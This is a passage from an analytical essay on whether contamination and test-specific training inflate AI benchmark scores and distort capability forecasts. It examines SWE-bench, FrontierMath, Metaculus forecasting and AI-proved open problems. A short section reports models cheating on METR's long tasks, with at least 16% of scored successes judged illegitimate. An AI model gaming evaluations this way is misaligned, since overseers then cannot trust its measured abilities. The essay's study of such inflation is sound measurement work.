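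A more obvious approach, comparing models released before and after a benchmark, was also tried. In one dataset, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions for 9 of 11 benchmarks. In a larger dataset, the only older models were so weak that the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on the averaging method. Newer models are more capable and more likely to have seen the questions, so release dates alone can't separate inflation from progress. Comparing trends on public and contamination-resistant benchmarks separates them better.

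### Why inflation could grow

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how benchmarks wear out. They write a system's score as

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where $q$ is its true quality, $\xi$ is systematic bias from causes such as contamination, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $B$ is the benchmark's validity. If $\xi$ is the same for every model, it disappears when a forecaster subtracts one score from another. If $\xi$ rises by 0.1 a year while $q$ rises by 0.3, a quarter of the measured growth is inflation.

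Validity depends on the individual items. Each item $j$ has a difficulty $\theta_j$ and an exposure $z_j$ between 0 and 1, which is how predictable it has become because it or a close variant is in the training data, or because developers have tuned their systems to its format. How well it distinguishes between leading models of capability $c$ is

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)\,(1 - z_j)$$

The function $\phi$ is highest when an item's difficulty matches the models' capability, and $B$ is a weighted sum of the $d_j$. An item of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.6 is 40% as informative as an unexposed one. Validity therefore declines as models outgrow the items and as exposure rises, unless someone keeps adding new items.

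Esposito and Zhang expect test items to get harder to replace, because few people can write questions that challenge the best models. As evidence, they cite pay data from micro1, a company that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. If new items arrive more slowly, the average item will be older and more exposed, and inflation will tend to grow.

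However, the model can't supply a value for $f$, because it is theoretical and has no equation linking exposure to the bias $\xi$. Exposure enters through $B$, which makes scores noisier but not higher on average. Noise alone wouldn't change the slope of a trend fitted to all AI models, but it could if the trend were fitted only to record-setters, since a noisier test produces more lucky records.

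*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) also reports that older benchmarks are more saturated, and that private test sets make no systematic difference once age is taken into account. It attributes the effect of age to repeated exposure to a fixed format, which encourages developers to optimize for that benchmark. But older benchmarks would also be more saturated if models had simply improved, so the finding is weak evidence of growing inflation. It is better evidence that keeping the answers secret isn't enough to prevent saturation.

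How developers train models is a stronger reason to expect inflation to grow. Training sets have become larger and contain more material that was deliberately rewritten, which can increase soft contamination. Reinforcement learning and most benchmarks both need tasks that a computer can grade, and METR observes in its January note that anything automatically gradable can become a training task. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, a tester would have to make them more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard.

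A horizon estimate can also depend on very few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that many of the tasks lasting a few hours were cybersecurity contests, and that public descriptions reveal what each one is about. The post shows that a company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on such contests, but it doesn't show that any company did.

Cheating may also inflate measured horizons more as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. Those tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon but barely affect that of a weak model, which fails them anyway. Even if reviewers miss the same proportion of cheating every year, $k$ can grow as models reach the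 longer tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claims a much larger gap than any of these. At 80% reliability, Naam estimates that horizons derived from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieve on the company's internal work, and 41 times as long for Google's models, and that the gap is widening. A constant factor of 33 would make a forecast date 18 months later. But these multiples combine inflation with the greater difficulty of real work, so even a model whose benchmark score was not inflated would show a gap.

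### Why inflation could shrink

Developers can filter test items out of their training data, and testers can retire compromised benchmarks, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. New benchmarks matter most for a capability index because the newest models get their most informative scores from the newest and hardest tests, which had less time to leak. Esposito and Zhang add that easy items are more likely than specialist ones to appear word for word in training data. If older models' scores came from more exposed items, inflation could be smaller for newer models, which would make the measured slope too shallow. New benchmarks protect less against training on the test task than against leaked items.

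Memorization also has limits. *Excess Separability* represents its contamination signal with a curve that levels off as a model is trained on an item more often, because it assumes further copies add little once the model has memorized the item. A company that has already trained on every public copy of a benchmark can't gain much more by training on them again.

A bounded score also limits inflation, but less than it seems to. Suppose every model has memorized half of a benchmark, and memory helps only on questions the model would otherwise miss.

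| True ability (%) | Score (%) | Inflation (points) | Inflation (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Inflation almost disappears when measured in points. In log-odds it falls until it levels off at 0.7, because a model that has memorized half of the answers makes half as many mistakes as it otherwise would, however good it is. This decline flattens the measured trend. Between the first and last rows, true ability rises by 4.3 in log-odds, while the measured score rises by 3.3. The share $f$ is about −0.33, and the true doubling time is a quarter shorter than the measured one. A forecaster who discounted the slope of this trend for contamination would move the date in the wrong direction.

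## Whether public benchmarks rise faster than contamination-resistant ones

If scores on a public benchmark are increasingly inflated, they should rise faster than scores on a protected benchmark that tests the same skill. Leaked answers can raise only the public score, so the gap between the two slopes indicates how much of the public trend is inflation. But the slopes can also differ because of starting scores, the mix of easy and hard tasks, or how much attention developers give each benchmark.

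Suppose a public score rises from 60% to 80% while a private one rises from 10% to 23%. The public score has gained 20 points and the private one only 13, but both have gained 1.0 in log-odds. Comparing them in percentage points would wrongly suggest that the public gain was inflated.

Log-odds don't remove the effect of difficulty. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, a gain in capability raises the log-odds of a score by that gain times the benchmark's slope $\alpha$. If all the tasks are about equally hard, $\alpha$ is large and scores rise quickly for every model, contaminated or not. When the public benchmark gains $r_{\text{pub}}$ in log-odds a year and the protected one gains $r_{\text{prot}}$, the inflated share of the public trend is

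$$f = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{prot}}}{r_{\text{pub}}}\cdot\frac{\alpha_{\text{pub}}}{\alpha_{\text{prot}}}$$

If the public benchmark gains 2.0 a year, the contamination-resistant one gains 1.5, and $\alpha$ is the same for both, then $f$ is 0.25. If $\alpha$ is instead a third larger for the public benchmark, $f$ is zero.

Developers also tune their models for the benchmarks they report, which are mostly public, so public scores can rise faster even without leaked answers. If the contamination-resistant benchmark has a familiar format, the same tuning raises both scores, and comparing them misses that part of the inflation.

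### Newer and older models at equal compute

One way around these problems is to compare newer and older models on the same benchmark while holding computing power fixed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this in work first published in July 2024, using 56 base models, which are models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention training on test-like material at about that time. They then fitted

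$$A = w\,\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $c$ is the level of compute at which scores start to rise above chance, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice or mathematics data and tested them again. The older models improved far more, and the gap almost disappeared. The researchers repeated the test on five newer benchmarks, using the same fine-tuning data.

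| Benchmark | Gap before fine-tuning (points) | Size of gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The results for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR matter most here. The operators of a public leaderboard had chosen both as unlikely to be contaminated, GPQA because its makers restrict access to the questions and MuSR because it was new. The gaps between models look small on these tests because all the models did poorly. As a share of the distance between the best and worst models, the newer models' lead was 14.5% on GPQA and 12.1% on MuSR, compared with 15.3% on MMLU. That lead vanished once every model had practised multiple-choice questions, so restricting access to GPQA's questions had not prevented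 this kind of inflation.

The adjustment greatly reduces the apparent progress in efficiency. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best score at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the two lines. After fine-tuning, the area shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. So brief fine-tuning could give older models more than four fifths of the apparent improvement since November 2023.

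I would not call all of that inflation, and neither should a forecaster.

Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches an older model some mathematics, so the newer models' lead on GSM8K may have been a real skill that took little training to acquire. The evidence for inflated scores is stronger on MMLU, which is supposed to test knowledge. When the researchers scored MMLU without listing the options, the lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8, so most of it came from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more.

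The study also holds compute fixed, but frontier models improve partly because companies use more compute. As a hypothetical example, if extra compute produced half of the growth in scores and training on the test task produced four fifths of the rest, $f$ would be 0.4.

The timing matters more for today's forecasts. A practice that spread through the industry in late 2023 would steepen a trend fitted to models from 2020 to 2024. Once every developer had adopted it and its benefits had levelled off, it would raise all new models' scores by the same amount, so it would not affect the slope of a trend fitted only to those models. The adjustment also assumes that the benefits level off. Otherwise, giving every model the same fine-tuning would not remove the advantage of models that had already used the practice.

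### Score limits over time

Later data can be used to check whether the lead kept growing. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Hanlin Zhang and three colleagues, estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. The researchers sorted thousands of open models that developers had already fine-tuned for use into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They estimated this score from the models in one period and checked it against those in the next.

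On four of the six benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the share of newer models below the old limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so at most about 4% beat it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found newer models ahead on all four. Together, the two studies are consistent with a step up in scores around late 2023 that had mostly ended by mid-2024.

The 2% is a share of models and does not measure how far scores moved. A handful of models could have beaten the old limit by a wide margin, and forecasters extrapolate from such record-setting models. The later periods were also only three months long, so slow growth in inflation could go unnoticed. The method can't detect inflation that increases with compute, because it already lets the limit rise with compute. The results are still evidence against a rapid, general rise in inflation among open models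 at a given level of compute.

The researchers also tested about 2,400 models from April 2024 to March 2026 that were missing from the leaderboard. The old limits mostly held. The main exceptions were on the hardest level of MATH, where the limit had already risen between periods. In a separate fit that used model size instead of compute, the limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the start and end of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the gains are 6.2 and 1.8.

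MATH has been public since 2021, so leaked problems could have contributed to the rise in scores. But developers were also training models to reason through mathematics problems, which would have raised scores without any leak. We can't separate the two explanations using MATH scores alone.

A second test in the same paper compares MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, with AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025. No model released before the competition could have trained on its published problems. The researchers fitted

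$$\text{logit}(\text{AIME}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\text{MATH-500}) + \gamma P$$

where logit means log-odds and $P$ is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025. A positive $\gamma$ means that later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, $\gamma$ was positive but not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.15). If there were no real shift, chance would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time.

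This counts against a large jump caused by leaked AIME problems, though the researchers say they can't rule out modest contamination. AIME scores are noisy because the test has only 30 questions. If newer models had also memorized more of MATH-500, both scores would be inflated and $\gamma$ might not reflect the contamination. A positive $\gamma$ would not prove contamination, because reasoning training may help more on hard problems than on easy ones.

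### Whether hiding the questions slows saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* compares many benchmarks at once. The researchers annotated 60 text-based benchmarks for 14 properties, including age, size, who wrote the questions and whether the test data are public. They took the top five scores on each, $s_1$ to $s_5$, and calculated a saturation index:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

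SE is the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores. The index is near 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, were still unsaturated after years of use. Hiding the test data made no clear difference to saturation. In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of test items predicted saturation most consistently.

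But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate, the chance that none of four would is 6%, so even if no private benchmark had saturated, that would have been weak evidence that keeping benchmarks private helps. Expert-written questions may also last longer simply because they are harder.

The index also measures how close the top scores are to each other, not how fast they rose or why. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its best models score only about 79%. LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new programming-contest problems, has an index of 0.77. Either figure could occur without leaked answers, since several companies may have reached the same level.

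The index values also depend heavily on the researchers' decision to use the square root of the number of items, rather than the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. The top five models on MATH-500 score between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the actual 500 items, the index would be 0.14. The ranking of benchmarks changes much less than the values do, but the finding that nearly half are saturated is partly a result of the formula. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether public scores rise faster.

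### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Two coding benchmarks allow a more direct comparison of how fast scores rise. SWE-bench Pro, released by the data company Scale AI in September 2025, uses the same kind of task as SWE-bench Verified but is harder. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, while Verified has 500, all in Python. Pro also has a private set. Developers have had less time with Pro's public tasks than with Verified's, but the public tasks are not protected from contamination.

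Developers reported most of the scores in the table themselves. The Verified scores for the first two models come from There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools, and their Pro scores come from AI Stats, a score tracker. CodingFleet, a coding service, gives both scores for Claude Fable 5 and its lead over Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus scores are the Fable scores minus that lead.

| Model | Date | Verified (%) | Pro, public (%) | Verified (log-odds) | Pro (log-odds) |
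|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 80.9 | 52.0 | 1.44 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 80.6 | 54.2 | 1.42 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 88.6 | 69.2 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 93.9 | 80.3 | 2.73 | 1.41 |

From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, the score rose by 13 points on Verified and 28 on Pro. In log-odds, the gains are almost the same, at 1.29 and 1.33, or about 2.4 and 2.5 a year. If $\alpha$ is equal for the two benchmarks, $f$ is close to zero. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) reports a score of 95.0% for Fable 5 on Verified, which would raise $f$ to about 0.12.

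Both figures are imprecise. If we treat the tasks as independent samples, the margin of error on $f$ is about ±0.4. A difference in $\alpha$ between Verified and Pro would add to this uncertainty. If $\alpha$ for Verified were three quarters of Pro's, equal slopes would give an $f$ of 0.25.

Digital Applied reports that the agent software can also change a model's Pro score by 10 to 20 points. A 15-point rise from 60% to 75% is 0.7 in log-odds, about half of the gain in the table. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the best score on Scale's uniform software was 61.5% in September 2026. If companies improved their software between models, that would have steepened both trends.

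The Center for AI Safety notes that developers were by then switching to Pro as scores on Verified neared the ceiling. If they had begun tuning models for Pro, scores on it could have risen fast enough to hide growing inflation on Verified.

Fable 5's score of 93.9% on Verified is suspicious for another reason. Even if it solved every task outside the 82 that OpenAI's audit found seriously faulty, it must still have passed about 50 of those 82. Some may have been possible after all, but recall of the original fixes could explain the others. In the extreme case, where no model could pass a faulty task without such recall, about 10 of the 13 points gained since Opus 4.5 would be inflation.

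Pro isn't a clean comparison, because it has the same problem. OpenAI judged about 30% of Pro's tasks broken, yet Opus 5.5 failed only about 10% of all tasks, so the model must have passed many of the broken ones. A model can pass some of those without inside knowledge because their tests are too lenient. Still, equal slopes on two benchmarks with similar faults are weak evidence that neither is inflated.

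A model might also look up the fix during the test instead of recalling it from training. To prevent this in its own runs of Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project's history after the date of the original request, because that history would contain the human solution. A model could still reproduce a solution it remembers from training.

### The private tasks

Pro's private tasks come closer to a real test. In the first results from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the private one. By June 2026, according to the benchmark guide Wombatech, Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had the best private score at 47.1%. That is 1.4 higher in log-odds than the private score of Opus 4.1, which was released about six months before Opus 4.6.

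Over roughly the same six months, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, or 0.35 in log-odds. The private set rose four times as fast, whereas growing inflation of public scores would have made Verified rise faster. Verified's faulty tasks could explain most of the difference. If they limited models that hadn't memorized answers to 84%, the best model's share of the solvable tasks rose from about 90% to about 97%. That is a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, which would be similar to the private set's rate.

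On Scale's public set, the best score rose from 23.3%, for GPT-5, to 59.1%, for GPT-5.4, a gain of 1.56 in log-odds. Comparing this with the private gain of 1.41 gives another rough estimate of $f$, about 0.09. But the two gains come from different companies' models, and Wombatech notes that some entries used different agent software. A better test would track the gap between public and private scores for the same models on the same software. If leaks were inflating the public scores more each year, that gap would widen with each new model. For Opus 4.1, it was 0.3 in log-odds.

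These comparisons suggest that most of the rise in coding scores didn't come from leaked public tasks, since a model with no access to the private tasks still improved quickly on them. But the comparisons can't rule out an $f$ of 0.25.

Results on one newer benchmark suggest more inflation. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results on coding tasks that include building features from open-ended requests. The basic solve rate was 39.8% for Opus 4.8 and 46.5% for Fable 5, a gain of 0.27 in log-odds. The gain between the same two models was 0.68 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro. If $\alpha$ were equal for all three benchmarks, more than half of the latest gain on the older two would be inflation.

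That conclusion would rest on a single pair of models and a benchmark that tests a different kind of work. GPT-5.5's basic solve rate on Senior SWE-Bench was 56.8%, well above Fable 5's, so the benchmark may depend more on skills in which Fable 5 improved less. Its tasks may also vary more in difficulty, which would lower $\alpha$ and make every gain look smaller.

### Rolling benchmarks

A rolling benchmark replaces or adds questions so that some are always newer than the models' training data. Its trend is harder to read than a fixed test's, because a lower score may only mean that the latest questions are harder. To measure how fast scores rise, testers have to run old and new models on the same batch of questions. That batch has to be newer than all the models' training data, or the newest models may have seen it.

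The most useful comparison on LiveCodeBench is between problems of similar difficulty published before and after a model's training data ended. If models do better on the earlier problems, and this advantage grows from one generation to the next, score inflation is growing. Comparing LiveCodeBench with LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder benchmark that also draws on recent contest problems, would reveal less about leaks. Both are designed to resist contamination, so a difference in how fast their scores rise could easily come from difficulty.

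Replacing a benchmark's questions doesn't guarantee that it will predict other abilities better, either. When Ho and colleagues used individual benchmarks to predict METR's time horizons, both LiveBench, which replaces its questions, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, though the tests included only a small number of models.

### A capability index from protected benchmarks

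Differences in difficulty can too easily distort a comparison between just two benchmarks. A capability index built only from protected benchmarks would average over many benchmarks instead. Ho and colleagues have published their code, and a fit takes a few seconds, so the main obstacle is data. Their method requires at least four scores per model, and only four of the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study were private. Researchers would have to add rolling benchmarks and treat each batch of questions as a separate test.

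They could then measure inflation on the public benchmarks by adding one term to the Rosetta Stone equation:

$$\text{logit}\big(\text{score}(m,b)\big) = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b) + \lambda_b\,(t_m - t_b)$$

Here $t_m$ is the model's release date and $t_b$ is the benchmark's. The new term applies only to public benchmarks and to models released after them, and $\lambda_b$ is the yearly growth of inflation in log-odds. If the capability of frontier models rises by $r$ a year, the inflated share of the trend on benchmark $b$ is

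$$f_b = \frac{\lambda_b}{\alpha_b\,r + \lambda_b}$$

The data would have to include small models as well as frontier ones. Capability and release date rise together at the frontier, so a fit to frontier models alone couldn't separate a large $\alpha_b$ from a large $\lambda_b$. A small model from 2026, however, may match a large one from 2024 on the protected tests, and if it scores higher on the public ones, inflation has probably grown. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, but matched models by compute.

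Epoch AI's index sets its scale with two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months apart. If the protected index used the same two, both indices would show the same rise from one model to the other, however inflated the public scores were. The reference models should instead be a strong and a weak one released at about the same time.

Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year. If a protected index on the same scale rose by at least 13, growing contamination could explain little of the trend. A rise of 10.5 points would mean an $f$ of 0.25 and a wait one third longer, and a rise of 7 would double the wait. The result would settle the question only if it held for at least a couple of years and in several skills, with the same models on both indices. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the yearly slope is uncertain by about 20% either way, so two indices based on different models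 could differ by that much by chance.

Even a close match between the indices would not rule out training on the test task, as the GPQA result shows. Detecting it would require some of the protected benchmarks to use formats that developers had not yet trained for, such as long projects with no standard form of answer or the unpublished research problems that Epoch AI uses in mathematics.

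## Progress on questions whose answers could not be memorized

A model can't memorize an answer that doesn't exist yet, or one that only the examiner has. If models improve quickly on such questions, memorized answers can't be the reason.

### Private mathematics problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the best-documented test of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days. The table shows Tier 4 scores before and after Epoch AI corrected the tier's faulty problems in June 2026.

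| Model | Original problems (%) | Corrected problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5 | – |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | about 75 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | – | about 88 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | 97.6 |

Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the test saturated. The repairs explain part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but none of the rise within the right-hand column. The score on the corrected problems rose by 5.1 in log-odds over the eleven months from GPT-5 Pro to Astra.

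OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems that other companies did not, because it funded the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the text and solutions of 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI kept the other 20 as a holdout set. If OpenAI's access had helped, its models should do better on the 28 problems it has. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the holdout set. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, and Epoch AI found that five of them were in the holdout set.

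Results on Tiers 1 to 3 are weak evidence in the other direction. OpenAI has the text of all 290 private problems in these tiers and the solutions to 237, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems outside the holdout set and 42% of those in it. Neither this gap nor GPT-5.4 Pro's gap on Tier 4 is statistically significant. Tier 4 has only 20 held-out problems, so even a 25-point advantage from access could go undetected.

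Astra missed only one problem, so its result leaves much less room for doubt. Even if all seven private problems the June update removed came from the holdout set, 13 holdout problems remain, and Astra solved at least 12 of them. This assumes that Epoch AI has not since shared more of the holdout set with OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 is also a useful check, because OpenAI's access is exclusive. Anthropic had neither the problems nor the solutions, and its model still scored about 88%.

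Stored knowledge can still help a model solve a private problem. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath has no problems that a model can just look up, but some require adapting a known result. In an earlier comparison on Tiers 1 to 3, ChatGPT Agent was the only model with web search, and it solved 14 problems that no other model did. Recalled answers therefore can't be the main explanation for the Tier 4 scores, though the scores may still reflect good use of the literature.

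### Open research problems

Even the examiner doesn't know the answer to an open problem. There is no fixed list of open problems, so we can't plot a score over time, but the kind of result that AI produces has changed a great deal in a year.

In September 2025 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper. The next month OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The newsletter of the design company ZURB recounts that the announcement was discredited within days, after Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, checked it. GPT-5 had retrieved solutions that other people had already published.

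In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős's about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes it as the first AI proof that would probably have been published in the field's top journal if people had written it. OpenAI followed this proof with ten results in August and solutions to 372 open problems on 6 October. Fortnow (2026) adds in *Open No More* that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that OpenAI tried more than 3,700.

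Three results from the second half of 2026 show what was unknown and how people could check the answer.

**VP ≠ VNP.** The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad - bc$. The permanent is $ad + bc$. For an $n \times n$ matrix it is

$$\text{perm}(A) = \sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all the ways to pick one entry from each row and column. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them have a minus sign, and this makes a fast method possible. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no fast method: no polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$ or $n^{100}$, is enough additions and multiplications to compute it.

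Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs within hours of each other in November. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

$$2^{\,c\,(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. A polynomial $n^k$ is the same as $2^{k\log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows any multiple of $\log n$, so no polynomial can keep up. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

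Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers this a much stricter test than journals normally apply. A human reader only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem.

**The polynomial Hirsch conjecture.** A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter is at most $n - d$ for a polytope with $n$ sides in $d$ dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only 5% above the limit. That left open whether the diameter is always at most some polynomial in $n$ and $d$.

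Most people would have guessed that VP ≠ VNP, so a model could have known the answer and lacked only the proof. By contrast, Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that experts were divided on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and that most would not have bet either way. An open online collaboration that Kalai led in 2010 failed to settle it (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). OpenAI's model proved the conjecture false by constructing polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any polynomial, and Lean checked the proof. The result has little practical use, since the smallest of these polytopes has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, according to an AI's reading of the paper that Huiberts reports.

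HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July, Claude Mythos Preview found that an attacker could exploit a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

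An attack is easy to check because it either recovers the secret key or doesn't. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's published code should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server to break the smallest version of HAWK. The larger versions are weaker than their designers thought but still impractical to break.

People helped with some of these results. In the prompts from the cryptography work that Willison (2026) reproduces, a researcher repeatedly refuses to let the model switch to an easier target and complains that models assume such problems are impossible and don't try. For the Hirsch proof, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the prompt or the amount of human guidance. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about using these results to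 judge what AI can do unaided. Human guidance has no bearing on memorization, though, since the people giving it didn't know the answers either.

Some of the solved problems may also have been easier than their reputation suggested. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may avoid a problem once people call it hard, so an easy solution can go unfound. That could be true of many of the 372, but it is hard to believe about VP ≠ VNP, which specialists had worked on for more than 40 years.

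### Predictions of future events

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers to the same questions about the future, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus selects the ten best bots by their results on other questions, combines them into a team, and compares the two teams.

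On yes-or-no questions, a team's score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that it and the other team gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. The table combines the results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) with the intervals that Metaculus reported for earlier seasons.

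| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero ($p$ = 0.94) |

The bots improved unevenly. They made no visible progress for a year, and Metaculus points out that their true score could have been about −15 throughout. The gap then nearly closed at some point during several months for which the table has no data.

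Each season has new questions, so an easier set could also shrink the gap. The spring 2026 interval is less than half as wide as the one from a year earlier, with a similar number of questions (99 and 93), so the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike. Either better bots or questions on which everyone is nearly certain would have that effect. Individual professionals still hold an edge, and took the top four places on the summer leaderboard.

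Some of the improvement came from the software around the models. Metaculus runs its own bots, all with the same simple prompt, and at least one had finished in the top ten of every tournament until spring 2026, when none did. On a leaderboard of 65 such bots, OpenAI's o3, a model from the previous year, came fourth.

Other contests also suggest progress. In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August, and AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second. With so few questions, luck could easily decide the winner. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached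 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion from a separate test.

Answers can leak even in forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) deals mainly with studies that ask a model about events that have already happened and try to hide the outcome from it. The training data may include text from after the developer's stated cutoff date. A search tool limited to old pages can return one that somebody has since updated. A question can also reveal its own answer. If a researcher can already grade "Will this happen before 2040?", the answer must be yes.

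None of this can happen in a live tournament, because there is no outcome yet to leak. But the paper's warning about copying still applies. A bot that can't see the professionals' forecasts may find betting odds on the same event, and part of its score then reflects the bettors' judgment.

### Whether recombining known techniques is retrieval

These results refute the claim that AI progress consists only of retrieving stored answers. In a more careful version of the claim, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has described language models as doing approximate retrieval, meaning that they assemble something plausible from pieces of their training data. On this view, a new proof can still be retrieval if all its parts were in that data.

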